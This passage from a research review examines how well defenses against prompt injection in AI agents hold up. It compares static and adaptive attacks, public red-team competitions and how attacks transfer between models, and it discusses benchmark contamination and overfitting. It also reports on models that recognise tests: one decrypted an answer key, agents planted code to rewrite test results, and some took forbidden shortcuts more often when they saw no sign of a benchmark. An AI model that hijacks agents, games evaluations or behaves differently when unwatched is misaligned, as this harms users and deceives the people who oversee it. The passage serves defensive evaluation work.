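Zhan and colleagues also compared attacks designed for a specific defense with attacks that were not. Perplexity filtering blocks text that reads like gibberish, as strings chosen by gradient methods often do. On the Vicuna agent, strings optimized without regard to the filter succeeded in 24% of cases, while strings optimized to read more naturally succeeded in 76%. A developer who tested only the first kind would have greatly overestimated the filter's protection.

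The tests covered each defense only separately, and results on such small models may not hold for larger ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that gradient-based attacks work less well on larger and newer models.

An attacker no longer needs much expertise to adapt an attack. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes how AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defenses (Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT), found their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to each one. The new attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

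He and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks against seven defenses on two small models. For each defense, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the seven defenses was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

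The static and adaptive rates are not directly comparable. The static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from only 40, because adaptive attacks take substantial resources to run. He et al. deliberately chose the 40 from cases in which a simple attack had already fooled the undefended agent. Even with no defense, the highest rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 46.2% (static) to 57.5% (adaptive), so the choice of cases and the stronger attacks explain part of the gap regardless of the defense.

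A fairer comparison sets each defense against the undefended agent on the same cases. On the 420 static cases, PIGuard cut the highest attack success rate from 46.2% to 5.7%, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. On the 40 adaptive cases, it cut the rate only from 57.5% to 50%, or from 23 successes to 20. MetaSecAlign kept more of its benefit, with a 25% attack success rate on the adaptive cases.

### Did the attackers have unrealistic advantages?

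Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with more access and computing power than a defender might consider realistic. They wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They also followed an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs is not comparable to encryption, which would take more computation to break than anyone has.

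The resources an attack requires matter to the owner of an email assistant, because a stranger who would need a cluster of GPUs to steal one bank code may not bother. Judging by the query counts, most of these attacks probably needed far less. When the evolutionary search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, it took a median of 14 queries. The highest median in any configuration was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its texts based on the responses it received. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings, revealed every secret in their instructions to it within 10 rounds.

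Inside knowledge helped attackers but was often unnecessary. The human competitors did not know which defense they faced, and the search beat MELON in most scenarios without a description of it. Seeing the model's private reasoning also helped. In Google DeepMind tests reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 61% of scenarios when attackers could read its reasoning and 73% when they could not.

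The objection is stronger for rehearsal. In AgentDojo, the attacker knows the user's request and can retry on an identical copy of the mailbox after every failure. The stranger who practices on their own copy of the email assistant still has to guess what the victim will ask and what else is in the inbox.

Attackers who cannot practice on the current model are also at a growing disadvantage. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The adaptive studies therefore show the risk from attackers who can query the product they are targeting, and probably overstate the risk from those who cannot. If a product is on public sale, it is hard to rule out attackers who can query it.

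### Have later defenses survived?

Developers of new defenses now often test them with an adaptive attack, but these attacks differ greatly in strength. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. The filter's developers used their full knowledge of it to write an attack that placed two passages at opposite ends of a document, for two chances to get through. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one question-answering test and 23.2% on another. Most of the defenses above did worse, but this filter faced only one attack design, written by its own developers, without the hundreds of revisions that Nasr and colleagues allowed. The developers of a different filter, in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), did revise their attack repeatedly and found one that got past their defense.

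A failed attack may also mean only that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its training defense against an attack that uses reinforcement learning. In most configurations no attempt earned any reward, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. The attack on Data Sentinel justifies this caution. The attacking model also scored poorly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

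He and colleagues built their own defense, RETA, based on their explanation of the earlier failures. Before each tool call, the model must reason about whether the call follows from the user's request. It is trained against an attacking model that is rewarded for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, which keeps the attacker from settling on one template.

RETA did well against the same six adaptive attacks, which succeeded on average in 2.92% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B. The highest success rate was 7.5%, or 3 of 40 cases. If those 40 were a random sample of similar cases, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. In some of the failures, the model correctly identified the planted instruction as untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway.

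With the defense, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks under adaptive attack, slightly fewer than with no defense and fewer than with any of the seven other defenses. In some failures, it refused to use outside data that the task needed. The attackers also had limited resources. Four of the six attacks used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer to write the injections, and none was allowed more than 260 queries per case.

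*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* covers nine configurations and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simple filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that such a filter can keep secrets out of responses, but checking the final response does not stop a hijacked agent from making a payment or sending an email along the way. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it is not yet known whether broader controls outside the model withstand strong adaptive attacks.

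The newest models are much harder to hijack. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's additional defenses switched on, in the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. They succeeded in 6, with a limit of 25 queries. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues' search had hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, without added defenses, in all 80 scenarios, and at least half of those successes took 13 queries or fewer. The attackers and defenses differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is large.

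Kurakin and colleagues wrote 100 new scenarios for their main experiment, in which the attacker's goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Because the goal is harmless, a model's ability to recognize and refuse dangerous actions doesn't protect it, so the results may overstate how often an attack with a harmful goal would work. The attacker was a team of 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 queries per scenario. Google's defenses outside the model were off. Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust of the seven models tested. When the attacking agents ran on any of three earlier Gemini Flash models, it resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they hijacked it in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320.

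## Which parts of adaptation make attacks succeed?

The attackers who broke the 12 defenses could try many texts, learn from the responses and write for one particular target, and in the competition hundreds of people took part. Each of these advantages makes a security test more expensive to reproduce, so a test designer needs to know how much each one contributes to the attacks' success. Several experiments have come close to varying them one at a time.

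### More rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents Security Arena, a benchmark in which one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model decides which conference papers to accept, and the attacker controls an author's reply to the reviewers. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to extract it.

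A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends early if the attacker wins. In each round the attacking model writes a text, the defending model responds, and a program checks the response for a forbidden result, such as the password. The attacker sees its earlier texts, the responses and the results of the checks. The defender starts every round with no memory of the previous ones, as the email assistant would if it opened each message in a new session.

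Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles that attackers had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
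| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Attacks succeeded 108 times over fifteen rounds, but a test that allowed one try per battle would have recorded 3 successes. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

Attackers won 3 battles in the first round and 32 in the next two, or 16 per round, before the rate fell to between 4 and 8 per round. More attempts of the same kind would not explain the rise after the first round, so something changed after the first response. The attackers may have learned from that response, or they may have used the first round for a harmless probe.

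The choice of scenarios probably explains part of the gap between one round and 15. Jain and colleagues screened and revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. Other tasks might show a smaller gap.

The models also had no live tools, so a success means only that the defender's output contained a forbidden string or decision. In one scenario, the assistant drafts replies to support tickets and must leave out a certain referral code. A reply to the attacker's own ticket that includes the code counts as a success even if no other customer would ever see it, and this scenario accounted for 30 of the 108 successes. But the checks also missed some successful attacks. When Jain and colleagues scanned the full outputs for protected text, the count rose to 152.

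### Memory

To isolate the effect of memory, Jain and colleagues ran 72 more battles on three scenarios, each limited to 15 rounds. In half the battles, the attacker could see its earlier attempts and the responses, while in the rest it started from scratch each round. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none.

Each combination of scenario, attacker and defender had only three battles per condition, so the individual results mean little. The overall difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, and without them the count is 11 of 36.

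Memory could help the attacker in two ways that this experiment does not separate. The attacker can learn from the responses, and it can avoid repeating itself. A model that cannot see its previous 14 texts may well write a fifteenth that is much the same.

Memory also helped Opus 4.6 far more than GPT-5.4. With it, Opus 4.6 won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2. The software around the attacking model matters too. In a competition on Security Arena, all the attack programs ran on the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, yet their success rates per battle differed by up to 23 percentage points. A developer who reports that an adaptive attack failed should therefore name the model and software used to carry it out.

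Defenders can benefit from memory too. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that forgot each round and 17 of 54 against defenders that kept the whole exchange. When its instructions took the defender's memory into account, it won only 8 of 54. An attacker can avoid this disadvantage by starting a new session for every attempt, which the stranger who emails the assistant may be able to do.

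### Tailoring an attack to a model

An attacker can also adapt attacks in advance. In January 2025, CAISI published an experiment on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now more than two years old, so the difference between the success rates of old and new attacks is more interesting today than either rate.

The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of scenarios. Specialists from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks for this particular model. They developed them on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack hijacked the agent in 81% of scenarios.

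The attack worked on held-out tasks, which the team had not used to develop it. This partly answers the objection that attackers in AgentDojo can rehearse on the victim's exact request. The attack also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, although the team had written it for the workspace environment. The team had fitted it to the model, and a stranger who subscribes to the same email assistant can practice on the same model. Someone working alone might find a weaker attack than a team of government specialists, though.

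### Repeating the same attack

CAISI also measured how much an attacker gains by sending the same text repeatedly. It used five goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program and stealing the user's files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

If every try had a 57% chance of success in every case, 25 independent tries would almost always have succeeded at least once, so the same text must have failed repeatedly in some cases. An attacker has to change the text to succeed in those cases.

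Tailoring made a larger difference than repetition in these experiments, but the comparison is not fair. CAISI repeated attacks that were already tailored, so repetition had less room to improve them.

A developer who reports only the average would also hide differences in harm. Attackers often reached the malicious program goal, which could let them take over the user's computer. They succeeded at data theft less often, but one success could expose everything the user has stored.

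### Many different attackers

A single attacker, human or machine, tends to return to familiar ideas. Gray Swan, an AI security company, brought in a wider range of people by running a three-week public competition, with support from AI developers and the US and UK government institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against agents based on 13 models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of this in its reply to the user.

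Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates per scenario were much higher. At least one person succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If the whole crowd counts as one attacker, that attacker succeeded in 35% of scenarios even against the most robust model.

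The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. After thousands of tries, participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. For a few models, the success rate per attempt increased when someone found an effective approach and reused it.

A crowd of attackers is useful partly because it may include the one person with the right idea. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in several scenarios. The attacks in the largest group presented the agent's situation as a simulation. They worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant had written all 63 texts. The best approaches also differed between the three kinds of agent, so a specialist in attacking coding agents may miss attacks that work on an email assistant.

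Security Arena provides some evidence that variety also helps when the attackers are automated. Opus 4.6 was the strongest attacker overall, with 53 wins in 315 battles, and GPT-5.4 was the weakest, with 17. But in a scenario about an online game's merchant, GPT-5.4 won all five of its battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Opus 4.6 lost all five. Five battles is a small sample, and in a later experiment Opus 4.6 won 10 of 15 against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scenario.

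Dziemian and colleagues warn that their setup favored the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where the agent encountered their text, and they knew exactly which action would count as a success. A real attacker would have to discover this information. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off their additional filters, and most models answered without reasoning first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They did not study attacks that unfold over several messages.

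The requirement to hide the attack lowered the measured success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply failed the competition's conditions in nearly half of those cases. The measured rate may therefore understate the risk from attackers who only want something like a bank code and don't care whether the user notices afterwards.

### Old attacks on new models

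Many fixed suites consist of attacks that once worked on another model, because rerunning an old attack takes much less work than finding a new one. Jain and colleagues tested how well such attacks transfer by replaying each of 62 winning sequences of texts from Security Arena three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials against the other two.

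| Model the attack had beaten | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| - | - | - | - |
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

If a developer had built a test suite from the attacks that beat GPT-5.4 and run it on Opus 4.6, 3% of the attacks would have succeeded, and Opus would have looked nearly immune. Yet live attackers beat the two models about equally often, in 9.5% and 7.9% of battles. The suite's success rate would have been low mostly because its attacks were meant for another model.

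A third of the replays failed even on the original target. A developer who reruns an old attack once after an update and sees it fail could easily conclude, wrongly, that the update fixed the vulnerability. Rerunning the attack several times before and after the update would make this mistake less likely.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on which model it originally beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this pattern, in which attacks transfer from robust models to weaker ones but seldom the other way.

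The results from Security Arena fit only in part. Attacks on GPT-5.4 usually worked on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks on Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate of the three, yet attacks on it seldom worked on the other two. Only 12 of the replayed sequences came from Opus, so this may be partly chance. Another likely reason is that Opus had a weakness of its own. It revealed the stored password in 9 of 15 battles, while the other two did so in one each. A larger follow-up confirmed the difference.

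Developers can fix one weakness and leave another untouched. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions to a document that contradicted the main text. In two scenarios where attackers forged someone's authority, their wins fell from 23 in 90 battles to none, even though the attacking model wrote new texts for every battle. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph. Across all six scenarios in the experiment, the attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%, whereas a suite that contained only forged-authority scenarios would have made the problem look solved.

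Attacks that beat strong models are a better basis for a test suite than attacks that beat weak ones, but they still can't reveal a weakness that only the new model being tested has.

### Are current models more robust?

Recent models resist known attacks much better than those of 2024 and 2025. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) tests 11 open-weight models with the static attack that hijacked GPT-4o in almost half of AgentDojo's cases in 2024, though the software around the models was different. The attack succeeded in fewer than 1% of 949 cases against five of the models, and never succeeded against two of those five. But it hijacked the weakest model, Inkling 1T, in 43% of cases. With a short added instruction to treat tool outputs as data, the rate was about 1% or less for ten of the 11 models. When nearly every model scores this well on a fixed test, the test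 can hardly distinguish between them.

Reflection AI's model, Beam, failed in 3.1% of the AgentDojo cases, or 0.3% with the added instruction. The company cautions that these figures apply to one fixed attack and not to attackers who adapt. It also had Gray Swan test Beam with an automated attacker that had learned from Gray Swan's competitions and could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. In prompt injection, as in several other areas of the test, individual attempts rarely worked, but an attacker that kept trying could still succeed in most scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios and software, so the attacker's persistence may not explain the whole difference.

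The replayed competition attacks also show progress, succeeding 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favors the newer model because the set includes attacks that had beaten the older one and none developed against the newer one. But the set contains at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 of its 2,679 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without them, the success rate on that model would still be at least 36%.

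Anthropic's models have also improved. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

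Tests with adaptive attackers support the same conclusion, but their results depend on the attacker's budget, as Kurakin and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 4 Argon showed. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports an adaptive attack success rate against coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Fable 5 is about five times lower, but the remaining risk depends on whether the rate is per scenario or per attempt. If it is per scenario, the attacker almost always failed, but if it is per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

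## How do systems come to fit the test instead of the goal?

When a system's score on a fixed test suite improves, the system may have become better at its job or only better at the suite. AgentDojo's standard static attack has been public since 2024, and in tests of Beam and ten other open-weight models, it almost never worked on five of the eleven. We can't tell from the score alone whether those five are harder to hijack in general or have learned to resist this particular attack.

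A system can come to fit a test in four ways, none of which requires anyone to intend to cheat. Its developers may train it on test items or close copies of them, or they may try many variants of the system and keep the one with the best score. The system may learn surface features that happen to mark the attacks in the test, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring or the test environment.

### Training on test items or close copies

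A test is contaminated when its items have ended up in a model's training data, so that the model can answer from memory. Close copies can be enough. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks.

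One could defend this kind of training on the grounds that the Arena's questions come from real users, so a model that answers them better is better at something people want. That defense is weaker for a security test suite, because attackers have no reason to send anything that resembles the tests.

Contamination is harder to demonstrate in guardrails. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, noted that the developers of most prompt-injection filters keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young thinks contamination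 may explain the drop.

The two sets of prompts also differed in difficulty and in their share of harmless prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or company business, which makes it harder to spot. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. That difference can't explain the whole drop. However Qwen3Guard classified the harmless prompts, its scores mean it caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap is due to memory and how much to difficulty.

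A small gap doesn't guarantee quality either. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points, but it sometimes wrote the harmful content a prompt asked for instead of classifying the prompt.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A test score is partly luck, so a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to pick a lucky one. If the variants are equally good and their scores vary randomly with standard error s, the best score will on average be too high by about 0.6s for two variants, 1.5s for ten and 2s for 27.

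Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test model variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The error ranges, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so chance alone could produce this difference. If those are 95% ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

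Two variants of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine other models ranked between them, but some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their test with identical copies is still persuasive because only chance could make the copies' scores differ.

The same thing can happen with a security suite. Suppose the company behind the email assistant writes 27 versions of its instructions, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 scenarios. If the results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one version passes them all, and the company can release that one. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, that version would have to pass about 626 scenarios instead of 300. Alternatively, the company could test the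 chosen version on 300 new scenarios.

In practice, versions of one product tend to fail on the same scenarios, so the chance of a lucky pass is below 74%. But developers usually read the failures and patch each one, and after enough patches, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the system will handle scenarios they haven't seen.

### Learning what test attacks look like

An injection filter can score well on a test by learning features that the test's attacks share but other attacks may lack. Li and Liu looked for words that are common in known injections and rare in ordinary text, such as "ignore". They had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one to three of these words, which people then checked. Four open-source injection filters classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%. One filter flagged a programmer's question about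 whether to ignore a warning.

Newer guardrails do better on these sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two made no mistakes, while IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But most of these guardrails look for harmful content rather than injections, so the comparison doesn't show that injection filters have improved as much.

A filter that relies on suspicious words annoys users with false alarms and may miss an injection that contains no such words. Many of the texts that beat filters in Nasr and colleagues' study read like routine office notes.

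Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the performance of attack filters depends on the source of the test items. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers to detect attacks from a language model's internal activity, using about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. On new texts from familiar datasets, the classifiers had an AUC (the chance of scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless text) of 0.997. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. With three other language models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points.

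Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier could get those right by recognizing where a text came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. The classifiers may have used other shortcuts, or the unfamiliar datasets may contain different attacks.

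The drop in accuracy also varied a lot between datasets. When one dataset was left out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. For another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. A developer can't use a good score on familiar data to predict which of these datasets a new customer's email will resemble.

### Exploiting the scoring or the test environment

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answer key. A correct answer obtained this way does not measure the model's ability to search.

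Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that this problem is especially serious for agents whose job is to find security flaws, because the skill being tested is also the skill needed to break the test, and breaking the test may be easier than doing the task. They cite an audit in which agents exploited every task in several benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench. In one method, agents planted code in configuration files to rewrite the test results. The agents' instructions encouraged them to cheat, so the audit shows that the benchmarks were vulnerable but not how often an agent without such instructions would exploit them.

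A scoring flaw can also inflate a security score without any clever behavior by the agent. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' fictional example, an agent writes a faulty testing tool, the tool crashes, and the crash is scored as a flaw found in the target program. The email assistant's suite could instead miss real leaks. If it counts a leak only when the exact bank code appears in an outgoing message, an assistant that leaks the code with spaces between the digits will pass. Training the assistant to raise its score on that suite could then favor versions that leak in ways the check misses. The automatic checks in Security Arena also missed some leaks, so this is a realistic worry.

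### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model that recognizes a test might behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and agent tasks came from tests or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model from each of three large developers did best in its family. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked, and the evidence on whether they act on that recognition is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's agent safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A newer model may be more sensitive. *Fable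 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that when one task included a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative. The most recent figure comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, as described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The audit report gives little indication of whether recognizing the test made those choices safer or less safe.

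### Does the reassurance from ImageNet extend to security?

The best-known evidence that reusing a test does limited harm comes from image recognition. For years, researchers had tuned their classifiers to the same ImageNet test set and published the ones that scored best. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers largely held. Gains on the old set corresponded to somewhat larger gains on the new one, whereas one would expect smaller gains if developers had only been fitting the old images. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images rather than to reuse.

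The size of the test probably helped. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a classifier that gets 75% right has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Among 1,000 equally good classifiers, the top score would overstate true accuracy by less than one point. Luck could inflate the top score much more on a suite of 300 scenarios.

The more important difference is that an attacker chooses inputs because a particular classifier gets them wrong, while Recht and colleagues collected ordinary photographs without selecting for such errors. Classifiers from the same period could perform well on new photographs and still fail on adversarial examples.

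Static tests may still give some indication of which defenses are stronger. Under Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search, the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro kept roughly the order they had under static attack. PIGuard and MELON, which had stopped every static attack, still had the lowest attack success rates, although MELON's lead had shrunk to one point. On MetaSecAlign 70B the order did not hold, and Spotlighting fell from third best to joint worst. The comparison can't be made on GPT-5 Mini, where the static attacks produced no ranking.

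A static ranking can therefore help a buyer somewhat in choosing between defenses. A certificate, however, is a claim about the level of protection, and even PIGuard, which kept its first place, protected Gemini 2.5 Pro far less than its static score suggested.

### Hidden and regularly replaced test sets

Two common remedies are to keep the test items secret and to replace them regularly. They help with some ways of fitting a test much more than with others.

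| How a system fits the test | Hidden test set | Regularly replaced test set |
| - | - | - |
| Training on test items | Stops copying while the items stay secret, but similar items still help | Limits how long a leaked item is useful |
| Choosing the best variant | Helps only if the tester limits submissions or publishes every score | Helps if the chosen variant faces a new set that played no part in the choice |
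| Learning surface features | Little help if the items come from familiar sources | Helps if the new items come from new sources |
| Exploiting the scoring or environment | Helps only if the agent cannot reach the answers | Little help if the scoring software stays the same |

Test prompts are hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because every prompt passes through them. Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive. A tester who wants to reuse a hidden test set therefore has to run the model elsewhere or trust the developer not to keep the prompts.

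Chatbot Arena also shows the limits of fresh questions. Visitors write new ones every day, but these resemble the old ones enough that training on Arena data still raises a model's score, and a company can still choose whichever variant scored highest, partly by luck. Fomin's classifiers reached an AUC of 0.997 on texts they had never seen, so a secret test drawn from the same datasets would have been just as misleading. Testing on a whole dataset left out of training is a better check, but Fomin warns that it measures how well a filter handles unfamiliar data, not an attacker who adapts.

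Abdelnabi and colleagues propose separate measures against agents exploiting the test itself. The tester should keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and plant canaries, which are secret random values, in places an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the tester discards the score. Before trusting a benchmark, testers could also spend up to a set amount, such as $10,000, on having an agent try to cheat on it. Because tests can go out of date, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks, for comparing agents over time, with a changing set based on recently discovered flaws.

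Replacing the items does not make the test adaptive. If the email assistant's company buys 300 new planted emails every month, the writers still finish each set before the assistant reads any of it. A capable writer who studied last month's failures would come closer to a real attacker, but the company would then be buying an adaptive attack spread over months.

Test items can also come from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which the unreleased model continues real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details. This makes the test more representative and harder for the model to recognize. It works well for finding failures that ordinary users will run into, but any attacks in those conversations were aimed at the earlier model.

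## What does the record of computer security certification show?

For decades, makers of encrypted drives, security chips and payment terminals have paid outside laboratories to test their products. The laboratory's report may lead to a certificate, a third party's statement that a named system met a named standard at a given time. One such standard is FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and guard the keys. Another is Common Criteria, an international framework in which a vendor states what its product protects and a licensed laboratory checks the claim. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces both to the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense about computers that hold classified information.

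Some certified products have proved easy to attack. The evaluators may have examined the wrong part of the product, not tested the attack that later worked, or certified the product despite a known flaw. The vendor may also have changed the product after the evaluation.

### Flaws outside the certified boundary

In December 2009, the German security company SySS reported that it could open several encrypted USB drives without the password. At least three of the models had a FIPS 140-2 certificate. The drives used AES, a cipher that nobody has broken, and SySS did not try to. According to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), a program on the owner's computer checked the password and then sent the drive a message, always the same one, that authorized decryption. SySS altered the program to send this message whatever password the user typed, and the drive decrypted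 its contents.

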